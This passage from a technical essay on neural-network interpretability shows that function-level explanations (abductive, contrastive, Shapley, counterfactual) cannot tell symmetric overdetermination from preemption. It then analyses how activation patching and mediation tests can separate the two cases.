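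In S at (1, 1), lowering x1 leaves b2 on, and holding b2 at its actual value of 1 keeps the output on. Neither input alone is a cause. Lowering both inputs turns the output off, so the pair is the cause, and Halpern calls each member "part of a cause".

The 2005 version gives a different verdict on S because it also lets us set some variables to values they did not have. To test x1, we can set x2 low. The output then depends on x1, so x1 = 1 is a cause in S, and x2 = 1 is a cause by the same argument.

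The 2005 version adds a safeguard so that this freedom doesn't make every backup a cause. Under the imagined change, the candidate must still be enough for the outcome even if we return any of the variables on its own side of the test to their actual values. To test x2 in P, we would have to imagine that x1 was low, in which case b2 fires and the output depends on x2. But b2 is actually 0, and if we return it to 0 while x1 is low, the output turns off even though x2 is high. The safeguard therefore rules out x2. It doesn't rule out x1, because if we imagine that x2 was low, b1 alone keeps the output on.

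If we delete the internal variables, both networks have the same single equation, which has the form of what Halpern calls the "naive" model of the two rocks. In P, the 2015 definition now counts only the pair as a cause, while the 2005 definition counts each input.

In this reduced model, the 2015 definition gives exactly the contrastive explanations. The inputs are the only variables left apart from the output, so a cause among them is a minimal set of inputs that can change the output while the other inputs keep their actual values. This is how we defined a contrastive explanation.

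The table gives the causes of y = 1 among the inputs at (1, 1). The last column is for the model that contains only x1, x2 and y.

| Account | S | P | Inputs and output only |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | neither | neither | neither |
| At least an INUS condition | each | each | each |
| NESS with a completed process | each | x1 only | each |
| Lewis's chain of dependence | neither | x1 only | neither |
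| 2005 definition | each | x1 only | each |
| 2015 definition | the pair | x1 only | the pair |

In every row, the last column matches the column for S. The reduced model has no variable that could represent one route blocking the other, so each account treats the inputs as if both routes ran freely. Leaving out the internal variables therefore makes P look like S.

### Whether each overdetermining event is a cause

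The accounts that distinguish S from P agree about P but give three different answers for S. McDonald and Dyrkolbotn both start from the intuition that each overdetermining event is a cause. Dyrkolbotn writes that if Jane and Julie each give Bob a lethal dose of poison, we recognize both as causes of his death, though neither was necessary.

McDonald describes a rule that respects this intuition. To test whether a cause acted along a certain route, we may change variables off the route as long as every variable on the route keeps its actual value. In S, we can switch off the second route without changing x1, a1 or b1. The output then depends on x1, so x1 is a cause, and by symmetry so is x2. In P, we can do the same for x1, so x1 is a cause. But to make the output depend on x2, we would have to switch off a1, which would turn on b2. Because b2 is on the second route, the rule does not allow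 this, and x2 is not a cause. These results match intuition for both networks, but McDonald notes that philosophers have constructed other cases in which the rule fails.

Halpern accepts that calling each overdetermining event a cause is arguably an advantage. He replies that his definition can accommodate this intuition, because what we call causes in everyday speech often correspond to parts of causes in the definition. His definition also distinguishes a fire that either lightning or a match could start alone from one that needs both. When both are present, the pair is the cause of the first fire, whereas lightning and the match are each a cause of the second. The 2005 version counts each as a cause in both cases.

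A voting example also favors the 2015 definition. Suppose candidate A gets 17 votes, B gets 2 and C gets none. Under the 2005 version, B's two voters are causes of A's victory. If eight of A's voters had chosen C, A would still have won, with 9 votes to B's 2 and C's 8. If one of B's voters had also chosen C, A and C would have tied at 9. Without C on the ballot, B's voters would not be causes, so a candidate with no votes changes what caused the result. The 2015 definition does not allow those eight hypothetical changes, and it does not count B's voters as causes.

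This dispute does not affect the contrast between S and P. The inputs of S have the same status as each other, whether we call them two causes, two parts of one cause or no causes at all, while the inputs of P differ in status.

### Dyrkolbotn's criticism

Dyrkolbotn objects to where the 2015 definition draws the line between preemption and overdetermination. In his main example, one full dose of poison is lethal. Jane gives Bob half a dose, Julie gives him a full dose, and he dies. If Julie could have given nothing, half a dose or a full dose, she is a but-for cause, because Bob would have survived Jane's half dose alone. Jane and Julie together are then not a minimal cause, so Jane is not part of a cause.

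Now suppose Julie's only options were half a dose and a full dose. Changing her dose alone no longer saves Bob, since two half doses are lethal. He survives only if Jane gives nothing and Julie gives half, so both women are part of the cause. Jane's status has changed because of an option Julie didn't take, although both women acted as before.

The result is also odd if we replace Julie with two people, Mary and Mia, who each give 99% of a full dose. Jane becomes part of a cause again, even though her share of the poison is smaller than before. If we excluded Jane because half a dose is too little to matter next to a full one, we would have to say how much poison is enough to count. Dyrkolbotn avoids this by treating anything that contributes to the outcome as a cause, so Jane counts whatever the size of her dose.

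Abductive and contrastive explanations behave the same way. We can treat the two doses as the features of a classifier that returns "lives" or "dies". If Julie's dose can be zero, her dose alone is the only abductive explanation and the only contrastive one, and Jane's dose is irrelevant. If Julie's dose is always at least a half, each dose alone is an abductive explanation, and the two together are the contrastive one. An explanation that leaves out Jane's dose therefore doesn't show that anything blocked Jane's poison.

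Dyrkolbotn traces the problem to the minimality condition and proposes the principle that "preemption requires proof" to guard against it. A candidate cause that would have made a difference if some of the known causes had been different should count as a cause unless there is evidence that something blocked it. This evidence must be the actual value of a variable that is not a cause of the outcome. Without that restriction, either of two overdetermining events could serve as evidence that the other was blocked.

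The 2005 version also violates this principle, in a case where two doses of antidote act like one dose of poison. Jane poisons Bob, June and Julie each give him the antidote, and he dies. Removing either antidote would have saved him, so June and Julie are causes. Removing Jane's poison would not have saved him, and she is not a cause under either the 2005 or the 2015 version, although nothing neutralized her poison.

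Dyrkolbotn also questions how the 2015 definition reaches its correct verdict on preemption. To show that x1 is a cause in P, we lowered x1 and held b2 at 0 while x2 was still high. No input puts the network in that state, because b2 fires whenever x1 is low and x2 is high. He finds it more natural to treat the value of b2 as evidence that the second route did not reach the output, and therefore that x2 did not contribute to it.

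P provides the proof required by his principle, because unit b2 is off, is not a cause of the output, and would have to turn on before the output could depend on x2. In S, b1 and b2 are both on and nothing shows that either input was blocked, so both inputs count as causes. If the only variables are x1, x2 and y, none of them can provide the proof, so both inputs count as causes under his principle even if the network is P.

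## The argument that function-level explanations cannot tell the two apart

Every account of causation that separates S from P does so by looking at b1 and b2, and abductive and contrastive explanations leave those units out. This is enough for a short argument that the explanations cannot show which kind of network produced a decision:

1. The abductive and contrastive explanations of a decision depend only on the classifier's function, its feature space and the instance.
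2. S and P have the same feature space and compute the same function.
3. At (1, 1), S is a case of symmetric overdetermination and P is a case of preemption.

By the first two premises, S and P have the same explanations at (1, 1). Any deterministic rule that maps explanations to a verdict, either "symmetric" or "preemption", therefore returns the same verdict for both networks, and by premise 3 that verdict is wrong for one of them. This is true however sophisticated the rule is. A random rule that returns "preemption" with probability p is wrong about S with probability p and wrong about P with probability 1 − p. Its two error rates always add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss that ignored the explanations.

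Premise 1 follows from the definitions, which represent the classifier only by its output function. In *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, Gorji and Rubin (2021) say that research on prime-implicant explanations commonly starts by treating a trained classifier's input-output behavior as a Boolean function, however the classifier was learned or built. Premise 2 can be verified by checking four rows of a table. Only premise 3 depends on a philosophical view, since the but-for test and Mackie's theory do not distinguish the two networks. Someone who prefers one of those theories can replace premise 3 with the fact that b2 fires in S and not in P. The conclusion is then that the explanations cannot show whether b2 fired, which requires no theory of causation.

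The argument works for any function-level explanation, meaning any explanation that the function and the instance determine between them, whatever happens inside the classifier.

Walkingshaw and Erwig likewise point out that two of their diagrams of causal stories can implement the same function from inputs to outputs and still have different causes. They conclude that one can't identify causal relationships just by changing a function's inputs and observing its outputs. That conclusion is too strong if applied to every case. At (0, 1), lowering x2 turns the output off in both S and P, which is good evidence that x2 = 1 is a cause in both. The problem arises only when two structures with different causes share a table of inputs and outputs.

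The difference between S and P is in the networks themselves, because b2 and the weight that inhibits it are there before anyone asks about causes. A skeptic could say that the two diagrams, by contrast, differ only in how someone chose to tell the story. As Walkingshaw and Erwig acknowledge, causation researchers often adjust a diagram until it gives the causes they already had in mind. This is how the variable for the major's "effective" order got into their example.

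### Which input did the preempting

One could add a default rule for interpreting the explanations. Perhaps preemption is rare, so we should read two single-feature explanations as a sign of symmetric overdetermination unless we have evidence against it. This rule gives the right answer for S and the wrong one for P, and someone might find the error on P acceptable.

P and Q are both cases of preemption at (1, 1), but x1 preempts x2 in P, while x2 preempts x1 in Q. Suppose the rule is given that preemption took place and only has to identify the preempting input. The two networks still have identical explanations, so the rule must return the same answer for both. If it returns x1, it is right about P and wrong about Q, and it no longer has a cautious default to return instead.

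Swapping x1 and x2 also leaves both the function and the point (1, 1) unchanged, so the full set of explanations at that point can't single out either input. A program that stops after finding one explanation returns only one input, but which one it returns depends on the order of the features and is the same for P and Q.

The explanations also stay the same for every network between S and P, even though gradually raising the weight w from 0 to 1 switches b2 off at (1, 1) along the way.

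### Explanations for every possible input

Explaining decisions at inputs other than (1, 1) would not help to tell S, P and Q apart. In *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025) proved that two classifiers compute the same function if and only if they have the same abductive explanations for every class. S, P and Q compute the same function, so they have the same abductive explanations for every decision they could make.

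Conversely, the full set of explanations determines the function. For output 1, the two-input networks have the explanations "x1 is high" and "x2 is high". Joining these with "or" gives the function. For output 0, the only explanation is "both inputs are low", which determines the same function by specifying when it returns 0. The proof relies on a result from the 1930s that the list of all a Boolean function's prime implicants is unique to that function. Someone who has the whole list therefore knows only what the classifier returns on each input.

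Listing prime implicants can also be a very slow way to find out whether two trees compute the same function. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev construct a family of decision trees with 2r + 1 features and 6r + 3 nodes, in which a single decision can have at least 2^r abductive explanations. For r = 9, the tree has only 57 nodes, but their prototype took almost 18 hours to list all the prime implicants. Comparing two trees directly is much faster. Their algorithm takes pairs of paths, one from each tree, that lead to different classes, and checks whether any input could follow both. The trees are equivalent only if no pair has such an input. On trees with 1,203 nodes, this took 3.7 seconds.

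### Shapley values, counterfactuals and causal explanations

Many other popular explanations are also function-level. One example is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and divides the credit for a result among the players. Each player's share is the average of what they add to the group over all the orders in which the players could join. For a classifier, the players are the features, and the value of a group of features is the classifier's average output when those features are fixed at their values in the instance.

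Suppose each input in the example is equally likely to be high or low, independently of the other. With neither input fixed, the average output is ¾. At (1, 1), fixing either input first raises this average to 1, and fixing the other then adds nothing. Each input comes first in half of the orderings, so its Shapley value is ½ × ¼ = ⅛. This calculation uses only outputs, so the result is the same for S, P and Q.

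Marques-Silva and Ignatiev warn against this version of the Shapley value because it can assign importance to features that have no influence on the decision. At (0, 1), for example, x1 is in no abductive explanation but still gets −⅛, while x2 gets ⅜. They prefer a correction that Létoffé and colleagues proposed in 2025, in which a group of features is worth 1 if it guarantees the decision and 0 otherwise. With this correction, x2 gets 1 and x1 gets 0 at (0, 1), and each gets ½ at (1, 1). The corrected scores summarize the function better, but Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that these scores are also identical for any two equivalent classifiers.

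Counterfactual explanations usually identify the nearest input that would get a different decision. From (1, 1), that means lowering both inputs to just under one half. The search only compares distances between inputs and checks the outputs, so it also gives the same result for all three networks.

The argument also applies to some explicitly causal explanations. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) apply Halpern's definitions of causes and explanations to classifiers. In their model of a classifier, every feature acts directly on the output, with no variables in between. They prove that on such a model, causal explanations that must hold across all possible inputs are the same as abductive explanations, and actual causes are the same as contrastive explanations.

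They present this equivalence as an advantage because it gives causal explanations the same formal standing as logic-based ones and still allows fast approximations. Their algorithms, which extend a tool called ReX, mask parts of an image and record how the classification changes. They take about six seconds per image on ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, and need no access to its weights or hidden units. But because the algorithms use only outputs, they cannot distinguish two networks that give the same output for every input.

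The limitation comes from the model with only inputs and output, and the definition itself can do more. Besides guaranteeing the outcome, a causal explanation must include at least part of an actual cause in every situation where its values hold and the outcome occurs. If we put the hidden units back and treat the four corner inputs as the possible situations, x2 = 1 no longer meets this condition in P. At (1, 1) it is true and the output is 1, but it isn't part of a cause. Restricting ourselves to explanations in terms of the inputs, we get:

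| Input | S | P | Inputs and output only |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | x1 = 1; x2 = 1 | x1 = 1 | x1 = 1; x2 = 1 |
| (0, 1) | x2 = 1 | x1 = 0 together with x2 = 1 | x2 = 1 |

The explanation for P at (0, 1) is longer because it includes x1 = 0. Although x2 = 1 already guarantees the output, the extra condition excludes the case where the first input blocks the second. The last column again matches the column for S, so leaving out the hidden units gives an explanation of P that would be correct only if nothing were blocked.

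The argument doesn't apply to methods that read a network's internal values, because they are not function-level. For example, Grad-CAM, which Kelly and Chockler compare with ReX, uses values from a network's hidden layers to highlight the important parts of an image. Such methods might still fail to detect preemption, since the values they use may not be the ones that distinguish it from symmetric overdetermination.

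### Programs that read the weights

Premise 1 is about the definition of an explanation, but the programs that compute explanations use the network's weights. This makes no difference with an exact solver, because the answer to each query depends only on whether some permitted input gets a different output. Many faster verifiers, however, are incomplete. They compute a range of possible values for each unit and return "unknown" if these ranges don't settle the query. To be safe, the explanation program must then keep the feature it was trying to remove. Because the ranges depend on the weights, the program could return different sets of features for equivalent networks.

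This happens with S and P. Suppose a simple verifier tracks the range of each unit separately, and an explanation program uses it at (1, 1). The program first frees x1 and keeps x2 fixed at 1.

- In S, b2 copies a2, so it must be 1. The output is therefore 1 whatever x1 is, and the program removes x1. It can't also remove x2, so it returns {x2}.
- In P, a1 could be 0 or 1, so b1 could be 0 or 1, and so could b2. One of the two always fires, but a verifier that treats the ranges separately can't tell, and must allow for both being off. It returns "unknown", so the program keeps x1. With x1 fixed at 1, b1 must fire, so the program can remove x2. It returns {x1}.

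If the program tries x2 first, it returns {x1} for both networks. So it returns {x1} for P in either order and, by symmetry, {x2} for Q in either order. In both cases it picks out the preempting input.

This makes the objection more serious than it would be if the sets varied at random, because the connection that does the blocking in P also makes the verifier fail there. But other things can also make it fail. Suppose we add to S a unit that would switch off the output, but fires only if x1 is both above and below one half. The unit never fires, so at (1, 1) both routes still run to completion and neither blocks the other. The simple verifier doesn't detect that the two conditions are incompatible. Whenever x1 is free, it can't rule out that the unit fires, so the program keeps x1 and returns {x1} in either order, as it does for P.

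A slightly better verifier also removes the difference between S and P. If it splits the range of x1 into low and high values, it can prove that b2 fires for low values and b1 for high ones, so x2 = 1 is enough in P too. The sets reflect how loose the verifier's estimates are, and inhibition is only one possible cause of that looseness. A person with access to the weights does not need such an indirect clue, because they can run the network on (1, 1) and see whether b2 fires.

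Marques-Silva and Ignatiev discuss a similar problem with programs that simplify formulas. McTavish and colleagues had earlier tested whether two trees were equivalent by reducing each to a shortest possible formula and comparing the results. But a function can have several shortest formulas. Unless the program always makes its choices in the same way, it could return different formulas for equivalent trees and wrongly report that the trees differ. The full list of prime implicants avoids this problem because each function has only one. In both examples, two results can differ because of the program that produced them, even if the classifiers agree on every input.

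### Networks that are only nearly equivalent

We built S and P to agree on every input, but two separately trained networks will rarely do so. Their explanations may therefore differ, and one might hope that the difference would reveal something about their internal structure.

The explanations can differ only if the outputs differ for some input. Suppose we alter S so that it returns 0 whenever x1 is between 0.2 and 0.3. At (1, 1), both routes still run and both b1 and b2 still fire. But x2 = 1 no longer guarantees the output, because x1 could be 0.25, so {x1} is now the only abductive explanation and the only contrastive one. Someone who expected preemption to produce a lopsided explanation would wrongly conclude that the first input had preempted the second, even though we changed only the output for some other inputs. We could alter P in the same way and get the same explanations.

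This example also shows that small differences in the function can greatly change the explanations. An abductive explanation has to hold for every input, so a narrow band of exceptions is enough to rule it out, even if no real input falls within that band. Two networks with nearly identical outputs can therefore have very different explanations even when they handle the case being explained in the same way.

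Among networks trained in a certain way, some quirk of the outputs might still tend to accompany preemption. An explanation that reflected the quirk would then be evidence of preemption. But we would first have to discover this connection by examining the insides of many networks, and we would learn nothing from the explanation that we couldn't learn from the outputs.

Exact equivalence is also more common than the objection suggests. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report McTavish and colleagues' finding that equivalent trees can make up a significant share of the nearly optimal decision trees for a problem. Changing w from 1 to 0 is enough to turn P into an exact equivalent.

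In some settings, the networks don't even have to agree on every input. Gorji and Rubin consider classifiers for which some combinations of features never occur. If doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together, "the patient took A and did not take B" is needlessly long, because "the patient took A" conveys the same information. They therefore define explanations so that a classifier's output on impossible inputs doesn't affect them, and two classifiers that agree on all possible inputs get the same explanations.

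This lets even more dissimilar networks have the same explanations. Suppose x2 is high only when x1 is also high, so (0, 1) can't occur. A network whose output copies a1, and in which x2 connects to nothing, agrees with S and P on the three remaining inputs. At (1, 1), "x2 is high" is one of its abductive explanations under Gorji and Rubin's definition, because every possible input with a high x2 also has a high x1 and gets the output 1. The explanation correctly states what guarantees the decision, even though this network has no route from x2 to the output that could be cut off.

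### The case for ignoring the wiring

One can accept the argument but deny that it is a criticism. On this view, S and P should have the same explanations because the two networks always make the same decisions.

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) adopted this as an axiom for attribution methods, which score each input's contribution to the output. The axiom, implementation invariance, requires a method to give identical attributions for any two networks that have the same output on every input. For explanations under constraints, Gorji and Rubin similarly require that a reason for a decision not depend on the classifier's representation.

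Kelly and Chockler discuss a related property called input invariance, which requires an explanation to stay the same when all the inputs are shifted by a constant and the first layer is adjusted to compensate. They note that some well-known attribution methods lack this property, and prove that their own explanations have it, provided that the masking values are shifted too. It would be hard to trust a method that gave a different explanation because someone had recorded the same measurements on a different scale.

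The weight w in the example shows why invariance is appealing. Every value of w gives the same outputs, so training that rewards only correct outputs does not favor one value over another. The final value of w may depend only on its starting value. A bank could then train the same model twice and find that one version refused an applicant because of missed payments, while the other refused them because of missed payments and debt. The applicant might reasonably see no reason to care about this difference.

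Researchers sometimes measure a feature's importance by averaging over many nearly optimal trees. If several of these trees compute the same function, that function counts several times, which distorts the average. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev cite this as another reason to identify equivalent trees and keep only one for each function.

### Paths through a decision tree

The strongest support for this view comes from decision trees, because researchers have used them to directly compare explanations that depend on structure with those that don't. A decision tree tests one feature at a time until it reaches a class. People have traditionally considered these trees easy to interpret because the path an input follows looks like an explanation of the decision.

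Consider a tree for the two-input function that tests x1 first. If x1 is high, it returns 1 immediately. If x1 is low, it tests x2. Another tree could do the same with the inputs exchanged. These are the paths, alongside the abductive explanations:

| Input | Path, testing x1 first | Path, testing x2 first | Abductive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | x1 high | x2 high | x1 high; x2 high |
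| (0, 1) | x1 low, x2 high | x2 high | x2 high |
| (1, 0) | x1 high | x2 low, x1 high | x1 high |
| (0, 0) | x1 low, x2 low | x2 low, x1 low | both low |

At (1, 1), the tree that tests x1 first never tests x2, though it would have if x1 had been low. It resembles P in this respect, and the other tree resembles Q. The paths therefore show which feature took priority, information that the abductive explanations omit.

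But at (0, 1), the path in the tree that tests x1 first includes "x1 is low". This condition is redundant, since the output is 1 whenever x2 is high. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev use this tree as their running example. Their algorithm starts from the path with both conditions, removes the redundant one and returns "x2 is high". It does the same for an equivalent tree.

In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) argue that this kind of redundancy is a serious defect. They prove that a path can be arbitrarily longer than an abductive explanation of the same decision, and that for some functions this is true even in the smallest possible tree. They also find redundant conditions in trees from textbooks and research papers, trees produced by standard learning programs, and trees optimized to be small. They warn that unnecessary conditions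 could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter for a diagnosis.

One of their examples is a tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip a message. The tree first tests the message's length and returns "skip" if it is long. If the message is short, the tree tests whether it starts a new thread and returns "read" if it does. For a short follow-up, the tree then tests whether the reader knows the author. The path for a short follow-up from a known author has three conditions, but "short" and "known author" are sufficient for "read", because the tree would also return "read" if the message started a new thread.

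The same tree contains a case like P. Suppose a message is short, starts a new thread and comes from a known author. The tree follows the path "short, new thread" and never reaches the test for the author. There are two abductive explanations, "short, new thread" and "short, known author". The path more accurately describes how the tree reached its decision, while the two abductive explanations better show which facts about the message were enough for that decision.

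Izza and colleagues make their criticism conditional on interpretable explanations being succinct. This is reasonable if an explanation is meant to tell someone what guaranteed the decision. If it is meant to describe how the tree reached the decision, "x1 is low" is not redundant at (0, 1), since the tree tested x2 only because x1 was low.

Walkingshaw and Erwig's software gives a similar result for the diagram in which the general's order takes precedence. If only the major orders a charge, the software identifies the major's order and the general's silence as joint causes. For the simpler diagram, where either order acts directly on the private, it identifies only the major's order. These results match the conditions on the two paths at (0, 1) and the causal explanations of P and S once we include the hidden units.

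Walkingshaw and Erwig admit that the general's silence seems a strange cause. They defend it by imagining that he would have ordered a retreat, so his silence matters because the private would otherwise have retreated. This changes the story, since in the original the general's order would also have made the private charge. The result is easier to defend as a description of the process. The major's order took effect only because the general was silent, although the private would have charged either way.

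### Guarantees, recourse and edits to the model

Both kinds of explanation are useful, but for different questions. Suppose the two-input function is part of a bank's loan model, where an output of 1 means "refuse". Let x1 be a score for missed payments and x2 a score for debt. An applicant has high scores for both, and the bank refuses the loan.

The applicant wants to know what to change, which researchers call recourse. The contrastive explanation at (1, 1) contains both features, so the applicant has to bring down both scores. This is correct whether the bank uses S, P or Q. An explanation that reported the preemption in P might say that the bank refused the loan because of the missed payments. The applicant could then spend a year catching up on payments and still be refused because of the debt. For recourse, an account of the network's internal process is therefore misleading if it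 leaves out the backup.

Function-level explanations also suit someone who wants a guarantee. A regulator might ask whether a high debt score is enough for a refusal regardless of payment history. The abductive explanation {x2} shows that it is, and it would still be correct if the bank replaced P with S.

Now suppose the bank decides that missed payments should no longer count. If the engineers set x1 to 0 for every applicant, the function is still enough to predict the result, because the edit changes only an input and the function already gives the output for every combination of inputs. S, P and Q will all refuse anyone with a high debt score.

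But the engineers might instead delete b1, the unit that turns a high score for missed payments into a refusal. They can't predict the result from the function alone, because no choice of inputs to the original network is equivalent to removing one of its units. After the deletion, S and P give different decisions for an applicant with two high scores, although they gave the same decision for every applicant before it.

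## Internal interventions that separate the two networks

Deleting b1 distinguishes S from P, but many other changes inside the networks do not. Whether an experiment distinguishes them depends on which unit it changes and on what happens to the other units meanwhile.

### Activation patching

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a popular kind of experiment, activation patching, in which one saves some of a network's activations on one input, then runs the network on a different input while overwriting the same activations with the saved values. In the paper's example, a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find out where the model keeps track of the landmark, one saves the output of one component on "The Louvre is in" and inserts it into the run on the Colosseum. If the answer shifts toward "Paris", the component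 carries information about the landmark. Patching a component that only registers that the sentence is in English has little effect, because its value is much the same in both runs.

Patching can go in either direction between an original run that shows some behavior and a contrasting run that does not. Noising inserts a unit's value from the contrasting run into the original run, which tests whether the unit's original value is necessary to keep the behavior. Denoising inserts the unit's value from the original run into the contrasting run, which tests whether that value is enough to restore the behavior.

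Heimersheim and Nanda warn that noising and denoising are not symmetric. They imagine three components, A, B and C, of which only C connects to the output. Suppose all three are on in the original run and off in the contrasting run.

| Test | C = A AND B | C = A OR B |
|---|---|---|
| Noise A or B alone | behavior breaks | no effect |
| Denoise A or B alone | no effect | behavior returns |

Noising A has no effect on the OR circuit because B is still on, and denoising A has no effect on the AND circuit because B is still off. Each method therefore misses components that the other finds. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) extends this result to larger circuits.

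Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of a component and its backup as an OR gate, since either is enough. But S, P and Q all end in the same OR gate, y = b1 OR b2. They differ in the values that reach the gate at (1, 1), so calling the arrangement an OR gate doesn't establish whether it is a case of preemption.

A patch normally affects everything downstream of the patched unit. In path patching, it affects only one chosen receiver, and the other receivers still get the unpatched value. Path patching can therefore distinguish two arrangements that ordinary patching can't, and Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it for this purpose. In one, A affects C only through B. In the other, A affects C directly, while B also reads A and strengthens or cancels the signal.

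### Ten tests at (1, 1)

The original run has input (1, 1), and the contrasting run has input (0, 0). Every unit is 0 in the contrasting run, so noising a unit here means setting it to 0. The table gives the output y after each test. "Recorded" means the unit's value in the original run.

| Test | S | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise a1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise a2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise b1 | 1 | **0** | 1 |
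| Noise b2 | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| Denoise a1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Denoise a2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Denoise b1 | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| Denoise b2 | 1 | **0** | 1 |
| Noise a1, holding b2 at its recorded value | 1 | **0** | 1 |
| Noise a2, holding b1 at its recorded value | 1 | 1 | **0** |

Three tests separate S from P. One is to noise b1, which tests the last link in Lewis's chain of dependence. That link holds in P, because a1 still blocks b2, but fails in S.

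Denoising b2 separates the two networks because the recorded value reflects what happened earlier in the original run. In P, a1 blocked the unit, so the recorded value is 0, and inserting it into the (0, 0) run changes nothing. In S, the recorded value is 1, which is enough to turn the output on.

The remaining test turns off a1 but holds b2 at its original value. Halpern's 2015 definition uses the same calculation to identify x1 as the cause in P. Path patching from a1 to b1 gives the same result, because b1 receives the new value of a1 while b2 still receives the old one.

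A test that separates S from P may not separate S from Q. Noising b1 leaves the output on in both S and Q, because b1 is already off in Q. Noising b1 and b2 in separate runs is enough to identify all three networks. The output stays on in both runs in S, turns off only when b1 is noised in P, and turns off only when b2 is noised in Q.

### Why changing the first layer is not enough

Tests that change only a1 or a2 don't separate the networks, even if we set both units at once or take their values from another input. The first layer is the same in all three networks, and the rest of each network returns a1 OR a2 whatever values a1 and a2 have. We could also get any pair of values for a1 and a2 by choosing a suitable input, so these interventions produce no output that we couldn't get by changing the input. The argument about function-level explanations therefore applies again, with a1 and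 a2 in place of the inputs.

In larger networks, the same problem can extend over many layers. If two networks are identical up to some layer and compute the same function from that layer onward, no intervention confined to the shared layers can distinguish them by its effect on the output, however many units it changes.

Setting a1 to 0 fails in P because it turns off the route that produced the output but also lifts the block on the backup. A test has to turn off that route while keeping the backup blocked. It can do this by intervening after the point where the backup is cut off, or by holding the backup at its recorded value. Intervening after the cutoff isn't always enough, though. Noising b2 does so too, but it has no effect in P because b2 is already off.

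The holding test also depends less on the wiring. In the variant of P where b1 does the blocking, noising b1 leaves the output at 1, as it does in S, but the holding test and denoising b2 still give 0. An experimenter who doesn't know where the block comes from should therefore test b2's recorded value, though this requires knowing which unit is the backup. None of the ten tests would detect a block inside a single unit.

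These results concern the output, but an experimenter who also watches b2 will see it turn on in P when a1 goes to 0. In S, b2 is already on. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) uses a measure of this kind for language models. It removes a component and adds up the changes in each later component's direct contribution to the output. In our networks, the direct contribution of b1 or b2 is what it adds to the sum b1 + b2, which the output unit compares with one half. When a1 goes to 0, b1's contribution falls by 1 in both networks. In P, b2's contribution rises by 1, so the total change is 0. In S, b2's contribution stays the same, so the total change is −1.

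At (1, 1), the sum itself is 2 in S and 1 in P. Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend graded measurements over yes-or-no ones, because a component can contribute without being decisive. Here a graded measurement would reveal the extra contribution in S. But if the networks output the sum, they would no longer be functionally equivalent, and we could tell them apart from their outputs alone.

### Total and direct effects

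This is the distinction between total and direct effects in mediation analysis, which studies how much of an effect passes through a given variable. The total effect of changing a unit is the change in the output when we recompute everything downstream. A direct effect is the change that remains when we hold some intermediate variable fixed.

At (1, 1), turning off a1 has no total effect on the output in S or P. When b2 is held fixed to isolate the direct effect, turning off a1 still leaves the output unchanged in S but lowers it from 1 to 0 in P.

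Noising and denoising also measure different effects, as Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove. Consider a unit M and write

- Y₁₁ for the output of the original run,
- Y₀₀ for the output of the contrasting run,
- Y₁₀ for the original run with M noised,
- Y₀₁ for the contrasting run with M denoised.

The denoising effect is Y₀₁ − Y₀₀, and the noising effect is Y₁₁ − Y₁₀. The difference between them is the interaction,

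noising effect − denoising effect = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀.

The interaction measures how much M's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. The total effect of changing the input, Y₁₁ − Y₀₀, is the sum of the denoising effect, the interaction and the direct effect Y₁₀ − Y₀₀, which remains when M is held at its contrasting value.

| Unit | Network | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Interaction |
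|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | S and P | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| b1 | S | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| b1 | P | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b2 | S | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| b2 | P | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An interaction of −1 means that the unit can turn on the output in the contrasting run, but the output in the original run stays on without it. In S this is true of b1 and b2, since either one alone keeps the output on. In P, b1 has no interaction because nothing else is keeping the output on.

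Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a negative interaction in several main and backup components of a small language model, and they associate it with backup compensation. In our example, a negative interaction does show redundancy, but the value for a1 is −1 whether the redundancy is symmetric or a case of preemption. To interpret the value, one has to know where in the network it comes from.

They also prove that the interaction vanishes if the rest of the network simply adds the two influences. We can check this by measuring the sum b1 + b2 instead of the yes-or-no output. The interaction for a1 is then 0 in S, where the two routes add up, but still −1 in P, because turning on a1 also turns off b2. So with the graded measurement, even interventions on the first layer separate the two networks.

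### Finding the preempting unit and its backup

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) is the most direct discussion of overdetermination and preemption in neural networks. Mueller argues that removing components one at a time misses both causes in symmetric overdetermination. In preemption, he claims, it finds the preempting component but not the backup, which we can detect only after removing the preempting one.

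His claim about overdetermination is right for S, where no single removal changes the output. For P, his claim about preemption is right if we take b1 as the preempting component and b2 as the backup, because removing b1 turns the output off and removing b2 does nothing. But if we take a1 and a2 instead, removing either one alone doesn't change the output.

Mueller's description of preemption suggests why. He writes that when the preempting component is gone, the backup produces the behavior. But if the backup does this perfectly, the behavior doesn't change, and the experiment doesn't show that the removed component mattered. The claim needs either a block that outlasts the removal, as with b1, or an imperfect backup. Backups in language models are usually imperfect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case where the backup made up for about 70% of the loss, leaving about 30% visible to the experimenter.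 *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) points out that it is unclear what a component's "true effect" is if other components fully compensate for its removal.

To find backups, Mueller suggests removing the components already discovered and looking for new ones that then affect the output. On P at (1, 1), this search takes a strange course:

1. Removing one unit at a time finds only b1, whose removal turns the output off.
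2. With b1 gone, removing a2 or b2 changes nothing. Removing a1 turns the output back *on*, because a1 was blocking b2.
3. With both b1 and a1 gone, removing either a2 or b2 turns the output off again.

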